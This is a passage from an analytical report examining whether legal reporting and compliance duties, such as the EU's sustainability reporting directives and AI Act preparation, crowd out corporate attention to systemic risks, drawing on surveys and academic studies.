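Sustainability reporting, in which companies disclose environmental, social and governance (ESG) information, is easier to study than privacy compliance. The reports are public, the laws requiring them took effect at different times in different places, and researchers can check some of the contents, such as emissions, against other data. Many of the harms the reports cover, above all climate change, also build up across thousands of companies, so these reporting duties concern a systemic risk.

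The European Union began regulating sustainability reporting in 2014 with the Non-Financial Reporting Directive (NFRD), which covered listed companies, banks and insurers with more than 500 employees. *Corporate environmental performance under the NFRD* (Ernst) explains that these companies had to describe their policies, results and risks on the environment, employees, human rights and corruption, but could choose their own format or explain why they weren't reporting. The Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive (CSRD) of 2022 removed the option to explain instead of reporting and added compulsory standards. It also extended to companies that met two of three tests, which the law firm Eubelius lists as 250 employees, €50 million in turnover and a €25 million balance sheet.

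Lawmakers then cut the scope of the duty before it had reached most of the newly covered companies. The new law, Omnibus I, entered into force on 18 March 2026 and is separate from the Digital Omnibus that postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties. Only companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in turnover now have to report, according to the European Parliament's *Certain corporate sustainability reporting and due diligence requirements (Omnibus I)*. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Sustainability Transformation Monitor 2026* (2026), a German survey, cites estimates that this removes about 90% of the companies from the scope.

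### The survey behind the "crowding out" headline

*State of Sustainable Business 2026* (2026) makes the most direct claim that reporting displaces other work. In April and May 2026, BSR, a non-profit consultancy with nearly 300 member companies, and GlobeScan, which sells research and advice, surveyed 124 senior sustainability professionals at companies with at least $1 billion in revenue. Compliance and reporting ranked first among the eleven topics in the survey, with 61% of respondents calling it a very significant priority. Climate target setting followed at 51%, while human rights reached 29%, responsible use of technology 22%, and nature and biodiversity 14%. Regulation was among the most important drivers for 76% of respondents, up from 31% in 2016.

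BSR (2026) summarises this as "Compliance Demands Are Crowding Out Strategic Value Creation". Strategic value mostly means growth, innovation and new products, so a company could lose much of it without giving any less attention to systemic risk. BSR and GlobeScan also write that companies are giving less attention to wider problems in their value chains, which is closer to this report's question.

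The ranking doesn't show that reporting takes up "outsized resources", as they infer. Respondents rated each topic separately from 1 to 5, so a high score for one didn't lower the score of another, and the survey had no question about how they spent their time. A respondent could rate a report with a legal deadline as a very significant priority even if it occupied only two people for six weeks a year.

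The figures on human rights are better evidence. In 2017, 46% of respondents said their companies assessed and managed human rights among their suppliers' suppliers and further back. By 2026 the share had fallen to 33%, although 79% still did this for their own operations (ESG Dive, 2026). Workers far down the supply chain are often the most vulnerable. Several buyers may also depend on the same mine or mill without knowing it, so a company that looks this far back could notice some systemic risks.

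With 124 respondents, the 33% figure has a margin of error of about eight points. If the 2017 survey was roughly as large as the 2016 one, which had 287 respondents, a 13-point fall would rarely happen by chance. But neither group was a random sample. BSR and GlobeScan invited people from their own networks, and the recent respondents may work for quite different companies than those of nine years earlier.

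### Budgets, politics and the law itself

Even if the fall is real, reporting is only one possible cause. Between 2025 and 2026, sustainability budgets shrank at 34% of the companies and grew at 15%, and a quarter of respondents expected a cut in the next budget. Teams are also slightly smaller than in 2016, with the share that have more than 50 people down from 25% to 22%.

Budget cuts and reporting duties can each worsen the other's effect on a team's remaining work. Suppose a team has 100 hours a month and its report takes 60, leaving 40 for suppliers and everything else. If the company cuts the team to 80 hours, the report still takes 60, because the law sets a minimum that the team can't trim as it could in the allocation model. The other work falls from 40 hours to 20, a drop of half, whereas without the report the same cut would have reduced it by a fifth. Reporting may therefore crowd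 out other work mostly in years when companies are cutting budgets for unrelated reasons, and researchers can't separate the two causes using a survey from such a year.

Politics probably matters too. In North America, 57% of respondents named diversity, equity and inclusion among the commitments most at risk, compared with 33% in Europe. EU reporting law weighs more heavily on European companies, so if reporting were driving the cutbacks, they should be larger in Europe. Chief executives have also lost interest, with 36% of respondents describing the CEO's office as very engaged with sustainability, down from 55% in 2016.

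The law's design may also explain part of the narrowing. Omnibus I also amended the EU's due diligence directive, which from July 2029 will require the very largest companies to look for harm to people and the environment in their supply chains. Where harms are equally likely or equally severe in several places, the directive lets a company start with its direct business partners. Some companies may look mainly at direct suppliers because of this rule, even if they have the staff time to look further.

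### Resources for reporting and resources for everything else

PwC (2025), which sells sustainability advice and checks companies' reports for a fee, surveyed 496 executives and senior professionals in June and July 2025. All worked at companies that reported, or expected to report, under the CSRD or the international ISSB standards. Over the previous year, 66% of the companies had put more resources into sustainability reporting and 65% had given it more senior leadership time, according to ESG Today's *Most Companies Say Pressure for Sustainability Reporting Increasing Despite Regulatory Pullback*.

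Defenders of compliance can cite this as evidence that duties bring new attention. But PwC asked only about reporting, while BSR and GlobeScan asked about the whole sustainability budget.

| Survey | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| BSR and GlobeScan, 2026 | Whole sustainability budget, 2025 to 2026 | 15% up, 33% flat, 34% down |
| PwC, 2025 | Resources for reporting, past year | 66% up, 5% down |
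| PwC, 2025 | Senior leadership time for reporting, past year | 65% up, 6% down |

Crowding out is likely at a company whose reporting costs rise while its total budget falls. The two surveys can't show that this happened, because they covered different companies in different years. Two thirds of PwC's respondents had headquarters in Western Europe, and almost half of BSR and GlobeScan's respondents were in North America.

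The only figures on working time come from edie's *The Reporting and Disclosure Temperature Check*, a 2024 survey by a publisher that sells memberships and advertising to sustainability professionals, mostly in the UK. Among respondents, 45% spent up to a quarter of their time on reporting and disclosure, 36% a quarter to a half, 12% a half to three quarters, and 7% more. The average is about a third if each band is counted at its midpoint. edie gives no sample size, so this is only a rough guide.

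How much of that third of working time counts as crowding out depends on how large the team would have been without the reporting. In a team of four, which is near the typical size (49% of edie's respondents had between one and four people), a third of working time is 1.33 full-time jobs, leaving 2.67 for other work. If the company would have employed four people anyway, reporting has taken all 1.33 jobs from other work. If it hired the fourth person because of the reporting, the team would otherwise have had three people, so other work has lost only a third of one job. edie's respondents didn't say which case described their team, though 55% thought it lacked the resources to deliver its reporting.

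When asked whether reporting and disclosure were helping or hindering their goal of driving climate action, 78% of respondents said helping. They may be inclined to think well of work that fills a third of their week, but they would also be the first to notice if reporting left no time for anything else.

PwC's results suggest that reporting could help by providing better information, which would make an hour spent on systemic risk more useful. Among companies that had already reported, 28% said they got significant value from the data beyond compliance. In that group, 28% used the data to a large extent in decisions about transforming their supply chains, compared with 7% of the rest. Together, these make up roughly 13% of all the companies that had reported, so at most of them the data had not had much influence on supply chains by mid-2025. The companies that gained the most had also increased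 their spending on reporting the most, so it is hard to say whether the data made them more attentive or whether attentive companies got more out of their data.

### What companies did after reporting became compulsory

Surveys record what people say about their employers. Three academic studies, by researchers who did not sell reporting services, looked for changes in what companies did.

In *Real Effects of a Widespread CSR Reporting Mandate*, Fiechter, Hitz and Lehmann (2022) examined the large listed companies that the 2014 directive required to report from the 2017 financial year. These companies increased their social and environmental activities, starting before the law took effect. The increase was concentrated in companies that had previously done little and reported little. Fiechter and colleagues also looked at new initiatives, internal systems and performance to check that companies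 weren't just describing themselves more favourably.

That pattern fits poorly with the neglect view, because the companies that had been paying the least attention to sustainability did more than the others. On that view, they should have produced a tidy report and done nothing else. Ocasio's idea that a new procedure can bring a new issue to managers' attention fits the result better, and so does embarrassment at having nothing to report.

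Britain provides a cleaner case because it required companies to report one specific number. From October 2013, listed companies incorporated in the UK had to state their total greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. In *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance*, Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues (2021) traced plants across Europe to their ultimate owners for ten years around 2013. They used a difference-in-differences design, comparing the change in emissions at plants belonging to UK companies with the change over the same period at plants belonging to listed companies in other EU countries, where the law didn't apply.

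UK companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to the comparison companies, and their profit margins did not change significantly. An earlier working paper by Downar and colleagues had put the fall at 14% to 18%, so the estimate depends substantially on the method. The published figure uses emissions that inspectors had verified at each plant, so creative reporting is unlikely to explain it. A public register already listed each plant's emissions before 2013, and the law only required companies to add them up and publish the total where shareholders would see it.

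Companies with many plants, in several industries and countries, cut emissions less than simpler ones. The law introduced other environmental disclosures at the same time, and Downar and colleagues can't rule out that these contributed to the cuts.

All of these plants belonged to the EU's Emissions Trading System, which caps total emissions and lets companies trade the permits. When a UK company cuts its emissions, it can sell its spare permits to a company elsewhere, so total emissions, which matter for systemic risk, may fall by less or not at all. These trades would also make the law look slightly more effective than it was if the buyers were in the comparison group.

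### Where the emissions are

Ernst studied the 2014 directive with a similar design, comparing EU companies with US companies that operated only in the United States, from 2010 to 2021. The estimated fall in total greenhouse gas emissions was between 14% and 22%, depending on the method, and it grew as more countries wrote the directive into national law. Ernst found no statistically significant fall in total emissions in energy, materials or utilities, the sectors that pollute most.

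The table gives Ernst's estimates for six of the sectors, converted into percentages, and the equivalent in tonnes for a company with average emissions.

| Sector | Average emissions per company (million tonnes a year) | Estimated change | Statistically significant? | Implied cut per company (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financials | 0.36 | −22% | Yes | 0.08 |
| Health care | 0.77 | −25% | Yes | 0.20 |
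| Industrials | 1.95 | −16% | Weakly | 0.32 |
| Utilities | 8.01 | −14% | No | 1.1 |
| Energy | 13.56 | −8% | No | 1.1 |
| Materials | 13.87 | −11% | No | 1.6 |

A 1% cut at the average materials company would reduce emissions more than the entire 22% cut at the average financial company. If the directive did nothing for heavy industry, it mostly improved companies that contributed little to the problem. Ernst leans towards this interpretation and recommends binding targets for each polluting sector.

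The estimates can also be read more hopefully. All three heavy sectors have negative estimates, and the one for energy is about the same as the 8% cut that Downar and colleagues found among UK companies. The study may have had too few companies in each sector to tell a modest cut from none, and its estimates are least certain for the sectors that emit the most. The energy companies' direct emissions also appear to have fallen by about half while their total emissions hardly moved, which is hard to believe.

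Several other things weaken the case for crediting the directive. Many of the figures come from S&P Global's model because the companies had not disclosed their own. Japanese and Swiss companies also improved their environmental performance after 2016, which Ernst attributes to an existing trend. And US companies with an EU subsidiary cut their emissions by about 19% compared with purely domestic ones. Ernst takes this to suggest that EU rules reach beyond Europe, but large international companies may have been cutting emissions for reasons of their own, which would then also explain some of the effect measured in Europe.

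Like Bennear's study of toxic chemicals, these three count against the idea that such duties produce only paperwork. They also share its limitation, since none of them examined whether a company neglected other problems while measuring its carbon.

### Limits that no single report can show

Sustainability reports list what each company does, but environmental damage depends on the total. For example, ten factories might each take 12 million litres of water a year from a river that can spare 100 million before its fish start to die. If all ten cut their use by 10%, the total falls from 120 million to 108 million litres, which is still too much. Yet all ten reports show progress, just as each of the ten employers could pass its own audit.

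A report can draw attention to the total if the company compares itself with an ecological limit, the amount of damage a natural system can absorb before it breaks down. Companies do this most often for climate, because there is a well-known global goal and a unit, the tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, that anyone can add up across companies. Net-zero targets are based on that goal, and only 27% of the companies in the BSR and GlobeScan survey had none. In Germany, Bertelsmann Stiftung found that 85% of companies measured at least some of their greenhouse gas emissions and 59% had climate targets.

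Biodiversity has no such unit. According to Bertelsmann Stiftung, few German companies do anything substantial about biodiversity, and only 12% of BSR and GlobeScan's respondents placed it among the three areas where their companies were most capable.

Biodiversity is on the CSRD's list, so a missing heading can't be the reason. Downar and colleagues note that greenhouse gases are unusual among the things companies report because people can measure them physically and others can verify the result. This fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument that incentives draw effort toward whatever can be measured. The difficulty of measurement would also be a problem for any rule that made companies disclose their dependence on shared AI systems.

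### Releasing companies from the duty

The cut in the CSRD's scope looks like a natural test of whether reporting was crowding out action. If it was, the companies that no longer have to report should now be doing more on sustainability, or at least planning to.

The German Business Panel, a publicly funded research project, reported in the University of Mannheim's *GBP Monitor in January 2025* (2025) that reporting costs often used up the money for new sustainability measures. Only 12.6% of companies thought the EU's reporting rules made the economy more sustainable. In the university's *GBP Report January* (2026), 68.7% of the affected companies said bureaucracy had stopped them from making planned investments in the previous two years.

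This is the closest thing to companies describing crowding out in their own words. But the second question covered all kinds of bureaucracy and investment, and a company that wants lighter rules has a reason to blame them for its decisions. When support for the cut rose from 57% to 65%, Jannis Bischof, the economist who directs the panel, interpreted the rise as a symptom of economic strain at companies that were postponing their sustainability work, not as a sign that they planned to do more (University of Mannheim, April 2026).

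Bertelsmann Stiftung, a foundation that does not sell reporting services, surveyed 473 German companies outside finance between September and November 2025. By then the European Commission had proposed the cut to reporting requirements, but lawmakers had not agreed on its final form. Among companies that answered in both years, the share saying that political and social debates were pushing sustainability down their agenda rose from 14% to about 62%. The share complaining of too little regulatory pressure also rose, by 32 points. That complaint fits better with the law having helped respondents get time and money from their managers than with it having displaced their work.

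However, the share of respondents who named a lack of staff and money as a barrier fell nine points from a year earlier. Lighter reporting may have freed some resources, or companies that planned to do less may have needed fewer.

Companies that sell reporting software have also run surveys about the cut, but their results need more caution. osapiens (2026) surveyed 403 managers at companies with at least 1,000 employees and found that 90% of the companies leaving the CSRD's scope (about 97 companies) intended to maintain or expand their reporting. Yet 84.5% of respondents expected that weaker regulatory scrutiny would eventually reduce internal resources for it. The second finding is more believable because a vendor has little to gain from it. Sphera, another software seller, surveyed 390 EU companies in mid-2025, and 46% agreed that the changes showed the EU "falling out of step with business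 ambition", according to Bloomberg Law's *EU Firms Worry Simplified ESG Reports Could Derail Green Aims* (2025).

The duty to report clearly affected how much attention reporting received. Before the Commission announced its proposal in February 2025, 80% of the mostly British professionals in edie's surveys were prioritising the CSRD. Edie's *Reporting and Resources* shows that only 19% rated it a high or business-critical priority afterwards, though the two questions differed slightly. In the same survey, 90% of chief executives were at least somewhat engaged with sustainability. Attention to the CSRD had fallen sharply without a similar fall in attention to sustainability as a whole, but edie did not ask what people did with the time this freed.

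### Why the test has not really begun

So far, there is no sign that companies released from reporting requirements are doing more on sustainability, and there are several signs of companies doing less. This is weak evidence against a simple version of crowding out, because most of the companies have not yet gone through the change in requirements.

In Bertelsmann Stiftung's survey, three quarters of the 184 companies released from the reporting requirement still planned to publish a sustainability report. A company that keeps writing the report does not free up the hours spent on it. It may continue because its customers, banks and investors still want the data, and it may already have paid for the systems that collect it.

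Many of the companies released from the CSRD had also never written a report under it. Germany had not yet put the original directive into national law when the EU cut it back, and nearly half of the released companies that still planned a report were planning their first. The cut spared them a future burden and some of the preparation for it. It also came during a weak economy and a change in political mood, either of which could push sustainability down the agenda whether or not companies had time to spare.

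A better group to watch is the "wave one" companies, which had to report for the 2024 financial year. Those that fall below the new thresholds are exempt for 2025 and 2026, so they have reported once and can now stop. Researchers could compare companies just under 1,000 employees with companies just over, provided that both meet the turnover threshold, and ask each how many people work on sustainability and what they work on. The questions would be most useful on matters the reports never covered well, such as suppliers' suppliers or the state of a shared river.

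If the companies that stop reporting keep their staff and move them onto questions about systemic risk, that would be the first direct evidence that reporting had been crowding those questions out. If they cut the staff along with the report, any attention those people had to spare depended on the reporting requirement.

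## Preparing for the AI Act: what companies examine and what they leave out

While many companies are dropping out of the CSRD, many others are preparing for new duties under the AI Act. The Act's high-risk duties don't apply yet, so the evidence from 2025 and 2026 covers only preparation. It is still useful because companies that prepare early can choose where to begin, and their choices give some idea of which risks they take seriously.

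### How ready companies say they are

Published estimates of readiness differ widely. Vision Compliance (2026), an advisory firm in Zagreb, reported in April that 78% of organisations had taken no meaningful steps to comply with the Act. According to IT Brief UK, a survey for the software company Conga found that 89% of business leaders in the UK, 82% in Germany and 68% in France thought their organisations were ready.

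Conga asked 1,501 people in revenue operations, sales and legal teams what they believed, but a sales manager may not know whether the company has a list of its AI systems. Vision Compliance assessed its own clients and doesn't say how many there were. Companies may hire a compliance adviser because they are less prepared than others or because they are more diligent. Both firms also have a commercial interest in their results. Vision Compliance sells advice on the AI Act, and Conga's study identified quoting and contracting systems, which its software handles, as a growing source of risk.

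The large consultancies have the same conflict of interest, and their results vary too. A survey by the data company CRIF, the consultancy EY and Business Circle, conducted about a year before the original deadline, found that 64% of companies had taken little or no action, although 73% saw a high or very high need to change their AI systems (Vienna.at). For EY (2025), the consultancy questioned 57 people at 55 companies to understand its own clients. Poland Insight's *EY* (2026) reports that over 70% of medium and large Polish companies were taking action, up 13 percentage points in a year. That rise is more informative than the other figures because EY had asked in earlier years too, though "taking action" could mean anything from attending a briefing to testing a system. In Deloitte's *AI Act Survey 2024* (2024), only 26.2% of companies had started preparing. That share has probably grown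 since then, but it is unclear how far preparation has progressed.

In June and July 2026, Ethisphere (2026) surveyed 134 organisations, most of them large and multinational, about how their ethics and compliance teams used AI in their own work. The survey asked about specific practices, which makes the answers easier to interpret.

| Practice | Share of organisations |
|---|---|
| Have a written AI policy | 85% |
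| Keep a list of approved AI tools | 78% |
| Monitor or audit the use of AI tools | 32% |
| Require staff to label AI-generated content | 21% |
| Require staff to document AI-assisted work | 15% |
| Measure AI's impact with defined metrics | 5% |

The most common practices are those a company can complete on paper. This may be symbolic compliance, or it may reflect a sensible order of work, in which a company writes a policy before checking whether anyone follows it. When Ethisphere asked what was holding back responsible use of AI, the top answers were inaccurate output and the exposure of confidential data, both of which are risks to the company itself.

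Vision Compliance also reports that 83% of its clients had no formal inventory of their AI systems and 74% had no designated owner for AI compliance. If that is roughly true elsewhere, most companies lack the register that defenders of compliance expect will reveal shared vendors. In the allocation model, they are still at the stage where compliance takes time but hasn't yet made each hour spent on systemic risk more productive.

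### How much time preparation takes

For *From Obligation to Specification* (2026), Lai, Giesselbach and colleagues surveyed 15 people who work on AI projects and interviewed ten experts, mostly in Germany. Fourteen of the 15 survey respondents rated the AI Act as at least "rather important", but only one reported that their organisation had fully implemented and monitored the Act's requirements. Six relied on documented reviews using checklists, tables or wikis.

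Seven of the 15 participants spent less than ten hours a month, or none, working out which regulatory obligations applied to their projects and checking that they met them. Some expected this work to grow by about half once the Act applies in full. For someone now spending ten hours a month, that would mean 15, well short of the 90 hours that compliance takes in the allocation model. But 15 people from the researchers' own networks can't represent all companies, and these hours exclude most of what a provider of a high-risk system will eventually have to do.

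At this stage, compliance seems to lose more time to other work than it takes from it. One respondent said the main challenge was finding the capacity to implement the Act while meeting daily delivery pressures, and industry interviewees said people often handled it on a best-effort basis. A team that can't find ten hours for a legal duty is unlikely to have had many for systemic risk. Lai and colleagues are designing an AI tool to automate compliance checks, which gives them some reason to emphasise how poorly the manual approach works, but it is hard to see how that would make respondents understate their hours.

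### Privacy teams take on AI

Companies often give AI governance work to their privacy staff. The 2024 *Privacy Governance Report* from IAPP, the professional association for privacy staff, found that 55% of privacy professionals worked in teams with responsibility for AI governance. Of these teams, 58% had also taken on data governance and data ethics, 32% cybersecurity compliance and 19% platform liability.

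Giving one team several more laws to follow seems likely to crowd out other work. But IAPP also reports that organisations responded with larger privacy budgets, growing teams and more senior leaders, as defenders of compliance would predict. Its figures don't show whether the extra staff were enough to cover the extra work. In the association's 2024 survey of more than 670 people in 45 countries and territories, 37% said they had too few AI resources for the governance work required, and 31% said competing priorities reduced their focus on it (Fuelle and Sentinella, 2025, *AI Governance Profession Report 2025*).

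Yener, Hassan and Bashir (2026), in *Who Governs Data in the AI Era?*, found the same mixing of roles in 1,143 US adverts for privacy jobs from the summer of 2025. More than half mentioned AI, and employers often added AI governance to an existing privacy job, though some created dedicated posts. The count included any advert containing terms such as "machine learning", so some employers may only have been describing their products. The work people do in these jobs may also differ from what the adverts describe.

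Which department handles AI governance affects what staff look for as well as how busy they are. Fuelle and Sentinella describe companies that build AI governance out of their privacy programmes, commonly by adding questions about AI to their existing privacy forms. That saves time and uses people who already know how to assess harm to individuals. But privacy forms cover what one organisation does with people's data, so an AI question added to them will probably also concern one organisation's system, unless somebody deliberately writes a wider one.

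### What compliance checkers ask

Companies without a privacy lawyer can use free online tools to check which parts of the Act apply to an AI system. One of the most popular had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026. Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, found 45 such tools and examined 12 of them, including one from the European Commission. They also invented six cases, including a CV-screening tool, a customer service chatbot and a spam filter, and ran each through the eight tools that use questionnaires, which produced 48 reports.

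Most of the tools could help a company decide which category its system belonged to, but far fewer dealt with what the company must do next.

| Subject of the provision | Tools that cover it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Prohibited uses; whether a system is high-risk | 10 each |
| Telling people about AI; whether a general-purpose model has systemic risk | 9 each |
| Overall duties of providers | 6 |
| Overall duties of deployers | 5 |
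| Risk management; data governance; technical documentation; human oversight | 5 each |
| Record-keeping; accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | 4 each |
| Assessing the impact on fundamental rights; registration | 3 each |

The tools could also misclassify a system. One chatbot running on the language model GPT-4o classified a high-risk system as prohibited. The chatbot classified the system correctly when running on GPT-5. Of 220 sentences in the reports that used words such as "must" or "should", only 52 gave the user an instruction. Most of the rest named duties without giving steps for meeting them. Some of the tools aim only to classify a system, so faulting them for not giving steps is a little unfair.

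In IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, a practitioner who has assessed about a dozen organisations describes teams that spend weeks debating whether they are providers or deployers, and then stop.

Tao and colleagues warn that relying on the tools could create a "false sense of compliance". That is plausible, since some auditors became less worried after using a fraud checklist, but Tao and colleagues did not study the tools' users. Six of the eight questionnaires also came with a disclaimer.

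For systemic risk in the wide sense, the tools' questions matter more than their errors. Tao and colleagues list ten kinds of information that the tools collect, such as the system's purpose, the user's role and the countries involved. None of the ten covers which other organisations use the same system. Nine tools cover systemic risk, but only in the Act's narrow sense. An employer unaware of that limit might conclude that its CV-screening system poses no systemic risk, even if several competitors use it too.

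### A start-up works through 14 requirements

Outsiders rarely see how a development team reacts to the law, but Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026) could observe one for *Engaged AI Governance* because Jarvers was also the company's AI governance officer. The company is a start-up with about ten people in development and related roles, and its AI products support training and work in industry. None of its products is high-risk, but its leaders had decided to prepare in case future ones were. It already held a certificate for its AI management system, so it was a more willing subject than most.

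Jarvers took 14 requirements from the Act's text, leaving out those that mainly concerned company leadership or outside auditors. In November 2025, three AI engineers, four software developers and a product owner spent 90 minutes on them, the most time management would pay for. Working in three groups, they noted what the company already did, what the product needed and how they might meet each requirement. Then all eight placed the plans on a chart of impact against effort.

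| Plans for | Impact | Effort | How the team saw them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency and human oversight | High | Mostly low | They help users, and the product already did much of this |
| Logging and performance testing | High | High | They help developers find and fix faults |
| Technical documentation | Low | High | It has "negligible" value beyond compliance |
| Data governance | Low | High | It is unclear what the duty means for a company that uses other firms' models |
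| Formal risk management | Low | High | It serves auditors, while developers already deal with risks as they test and debug |

The team welcomed logging because it already wanted a way to trace errors, and customers' descriptions of faults were often incomplete. After the team installed a logging tool, an engineer said, "Now we can trace exactly what happened." Defenders of compliance expect this kind of benefit, but the team had wanted the tool anyway.

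The company had limited time even for the popular plan. Two developers spent about 32 hours over two days installing the tool. When they hit a technical problem on the first day, the chief technology officer gave them only one more day because a longer delay might have made the company miss a customer's deadline. Drawing diagrams for the technical documentation took about eight hours, and checking that users knew they were dealing with AI took two. After the workshop, seven of the eight participants agreed that governance requirements compete with product quality for limited time and resources.

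The three tasks took 42 hours, within eight weeks of the workshop. That is about 1.3% of the 3,200 hours that ten people working 40 hours a week would have worked in that time, and only ten of the 42 hours went on things the developers hadn't already wanted. The total leaves out the workshop, Jarvers's preparation and the other 11 requirements, so compliance as a whole will take more time. But the scare over the deadline suggests that compliance can compete with other work even when it takes a small share of the year, if it arrives in a busy week.

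The participants' comparison of governance with product quality did not include systemic risk. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos conclude that developers engage with a requirement when they can see that it helps users or their own work, and are liable to treat the rest as box-ticking. They would probably treat systemic risk that way, since most of the people who would benefit from work on it are neither the company's users nor its developers. The team had an example in its own work, because the start-up, like many companies, builds on other firms' models. This came up as a reason why the data governance duty was hard to apply, but none of the 14 plans deals with what would happen if one of those models failed for everyone who uses it.

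The list probably influenced that outcome, much as the shortened fault trees influenced what students thought of. The evidence also comes from only one small company. Participants gave their names on the surveys and knew the organiser was a colleague with a stake in the results, so some may have been polite about governance. That makes the less polite answer, from the seven, more believable.

### When nobody insists on the form

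The start-up's managers had put governance on the agenda. In *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* ("RAI" stands for "responsible AI"), Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied a technology organisation that left more to its staff. Its committed governance team had written templates for assessing AI risks and offered training and coaching. Over about 22 hours in 2023, the researchers sat in on meetings and working sessions and interviewed staff.

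Data scientists largely ignored the templates. One developer said she would use them only if the organisation made her. One team filled them in after finishing the work, to demonstrate compliance to clients. A data scientist working through a related design template skipped the sections on fairness and validation but completed the part on data sources, which helped with her immediate task. When the researchers asked about possible concerns, another data scientist immediately said the project had none.

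These observations come from a single organisation, but they are rare evidence of what staff paid attention to before the AI Act, when they were mostly free to ignore the forms. The data scientists gave almost no thought to harms their own system might cause, so they were probably not thinking about harms across many organisations either. That supports the neglect view. It also suggests that staff would complete a compulsory form, but perhaps with as little thought.

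Nahar and colleagues then tried to improve the attention practitioners give to possible harms. They built an interactive version of Microsoft's responsible AI assessment template and asked 29 practitioners, most of whom had no special interest in responsible AI, to use it for their own systems. Some saw ordinary AI-generated stories about possible harms, and others saw stories written to be concrete, severe and surprising. In one of the second kind, an algorithm that schedules lift repairs gives low priority to a lift used only by one disabled employee. The lift breaks down and traps him, and it turns out that dozens of buildings have the same system and the same neglected lifts.

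Practitioners who saw the surprising stories spent about ten times as long identifying harms as those who saw the ordinary ones, and found about five times as many new categories of harm. Both groups used the same template, so a form with good prompts doesn't have to narrow people's attention. The lift story shows that a prompt can include a harm spread across many organisations. But the participants had set time aside for a study, while at work they would also have had a client deadline, and nobody has checked whether the effect lasts.

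### What 200 large companies say in public

The broadest evidence on what companies leave out comes from their own documents. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) covers the world's 100 largest listed companies and a random 100 of the next 900. The researchers collected 539 documents, including an annual report from every company, and recorded which of 24 AI risks each company mentioned, whether or not it described a response. A language model did the first coding, and people checked every result. The researchers also emailed 178 of the companies to ask for corrections and missing documents, and 16 replied.

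Among the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged none of the 24 risks, as did an estimated 62% of the largest 1,000, with a margin of error of eight percentage points. The researchers compared these results with an earlier study in which 272 experts judged how likely each risk was to cause severe harm by 2030 if companies and governments took no new measures.

| Risk | Among the experts' five most severe? | Acknowledged by the 100 largest | Estimate for the largest 1,000 |
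|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | No | 41% | 18.5% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Yes | 35% | 16.1% |
| Fraud and scams | No | 29% | 11.0% |
| Loss of privacy | No | 26% | 11.6% |
| Devaluation of human creativity | No | 25% | 10.6% |
| False information | Yes | 16% | 8.8% |
| Environmental harm | No | 16% | 6.1% |
| Dangerous capabilities | Yes | 4% | 0.4% |
| Inequality and unemployment | No | 3% | 3.0% |
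| Competitive racing between developers | Yes | 0% | 0.9% |
| Concentration of power | Yes | 0% | 0.0% |

Weapons and cyberattacks may be only an apparent exception. Both experts and companies put them near the top, but the category ranges from hacking to biological weapons, and many companies were probably thinking of criminals using AI to attack their computers.

Saeri and colleagues ranked the risks by severity and by how many companies acknowledged them, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A rank correlation is 1 if the two orders are identical, −1 if one reverses the other and 0 if they are unrelated. The result was −0.16, with a 95% interval from −0.54 to 0.28. The 23 risks are too few to distinguish a moderate tendency to avoid mentioning the worst risks from a weak tendency to mention them, but companies' statements are unlikely to follow the experts' priorities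 closely. The experts could be wrong, since most of these harms haven't happened yet and people who specialise in AI risk may worry more than others.

Companies were more likely to acknowledge a risk when experts rated their sector as more vulnerable to it, by about 7 percentage points for each extra point on a five-point scale. The sector's responsibility for the risk made no such difference. Of the 13 developers of general-purpose models among the 100 largest companies, 11 acknowledged discrimination as a risk and only two acknowledged misalignment. The sample includes only listed companies, so it excludes OpenAI and Anthropic.

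The researchers' own list of 24 risks includes discrimination and failures among interacting AI agents, but it has no separate category for the risk of many organisations relying on the same tool. If one of the 200 companies had written about shared hiring software, the study might have counted it under discrimination or missed it.

### One pattern, three explanations

The risks that companies mention most, including discrimination, privacy and fraud, are largely ones that laws already cover. One explanation is crowding out, in which staff write about what the law requires and have no time left for concentration of power. Another is neglect, in which companies mention these risks because they can lead to lawsuits and losses, while the harm from concentrated power falls on others. The two explanations are hard to separate using the public record, because laws often make harms costly to the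 companies that cause them.

Environmental harm builds up across many companies, yet 16 of the 100 largest acknowledged that AI contributes to it, compared with three for inequality and unemployment and four for loss of human agency. One possible reason is that many large companies already had sustainability teams and reports in which to raise it, which would support the view that compliance builds capacity. But AI's electricity use also appears on a company's own bills, so the neglect view can explain the figure almost as well.

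Saeri and colleagues also have no earlier measurement to compare with theirs, so a company that had stopped studying its dependence on a few AI suppliers would look the same in their data as one that had never started. Researchers could code older annual reports in the same way, but the reports would show only whether companies used to write about such risks.

Public statements also don't show how much attention a company is paying to a risk at a given time. A single sentence from a lawyer counts as an acknowledgement, while a long discussion in a private board meeting doesn't. A developer may also have good legal reasons not to say publicly that it is racing its competitors at the expense of safety, even if its managers often discuss it.

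Interviews suggest that some staff think about wider harms. For *Trust and Transparency in AI*, McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK, who raised concerns about political radicalisation, loss of culture and growing social inequality. The study covered the EU's seven principles for trustworthy AI, one of which is societal and environmental well-being, so the interviewers may have prompted these answers. If so, it is still encouraging that staff raised these concerns when asked.

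The same people described workplaces where such a concern would probably not be pursued. Ten of the 15 said that departments worked in silos, and ten said they had to have blind faith that third parties complied with the rules. Thirteen complained of a rush to introduce AI without properly considering the risks. Together with the missed hours Lai and colleagues heard about and the start-up's customer deadline, these accounts suggest that pressure to release products currently does more than compliance to keep people from thinking about systemic risk. That may change once the high-risk duties apply and companies can be fined for not meeting them.

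A few companies in the sample omitted the subject even though it was on their list. Alphabet and Meta are among the 13 developers of general-purpose models, and they also run platforms whose systemic risks the DSA requires them to assess every year.

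## When assessing systemic risk is itself a legal duty

The DSA requires the owners of the largest online platforms and search engines to assess systemic risk, and the AI Act requires the same of the developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Compliance can't crowd out systemic risk at these companies by omitting it, but staff may still treat the assessment as one more form to fill in. The platforms have been through three yearly rounds of assessment. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises AI models, has been able to enforce the developers' duties only since August 2026.

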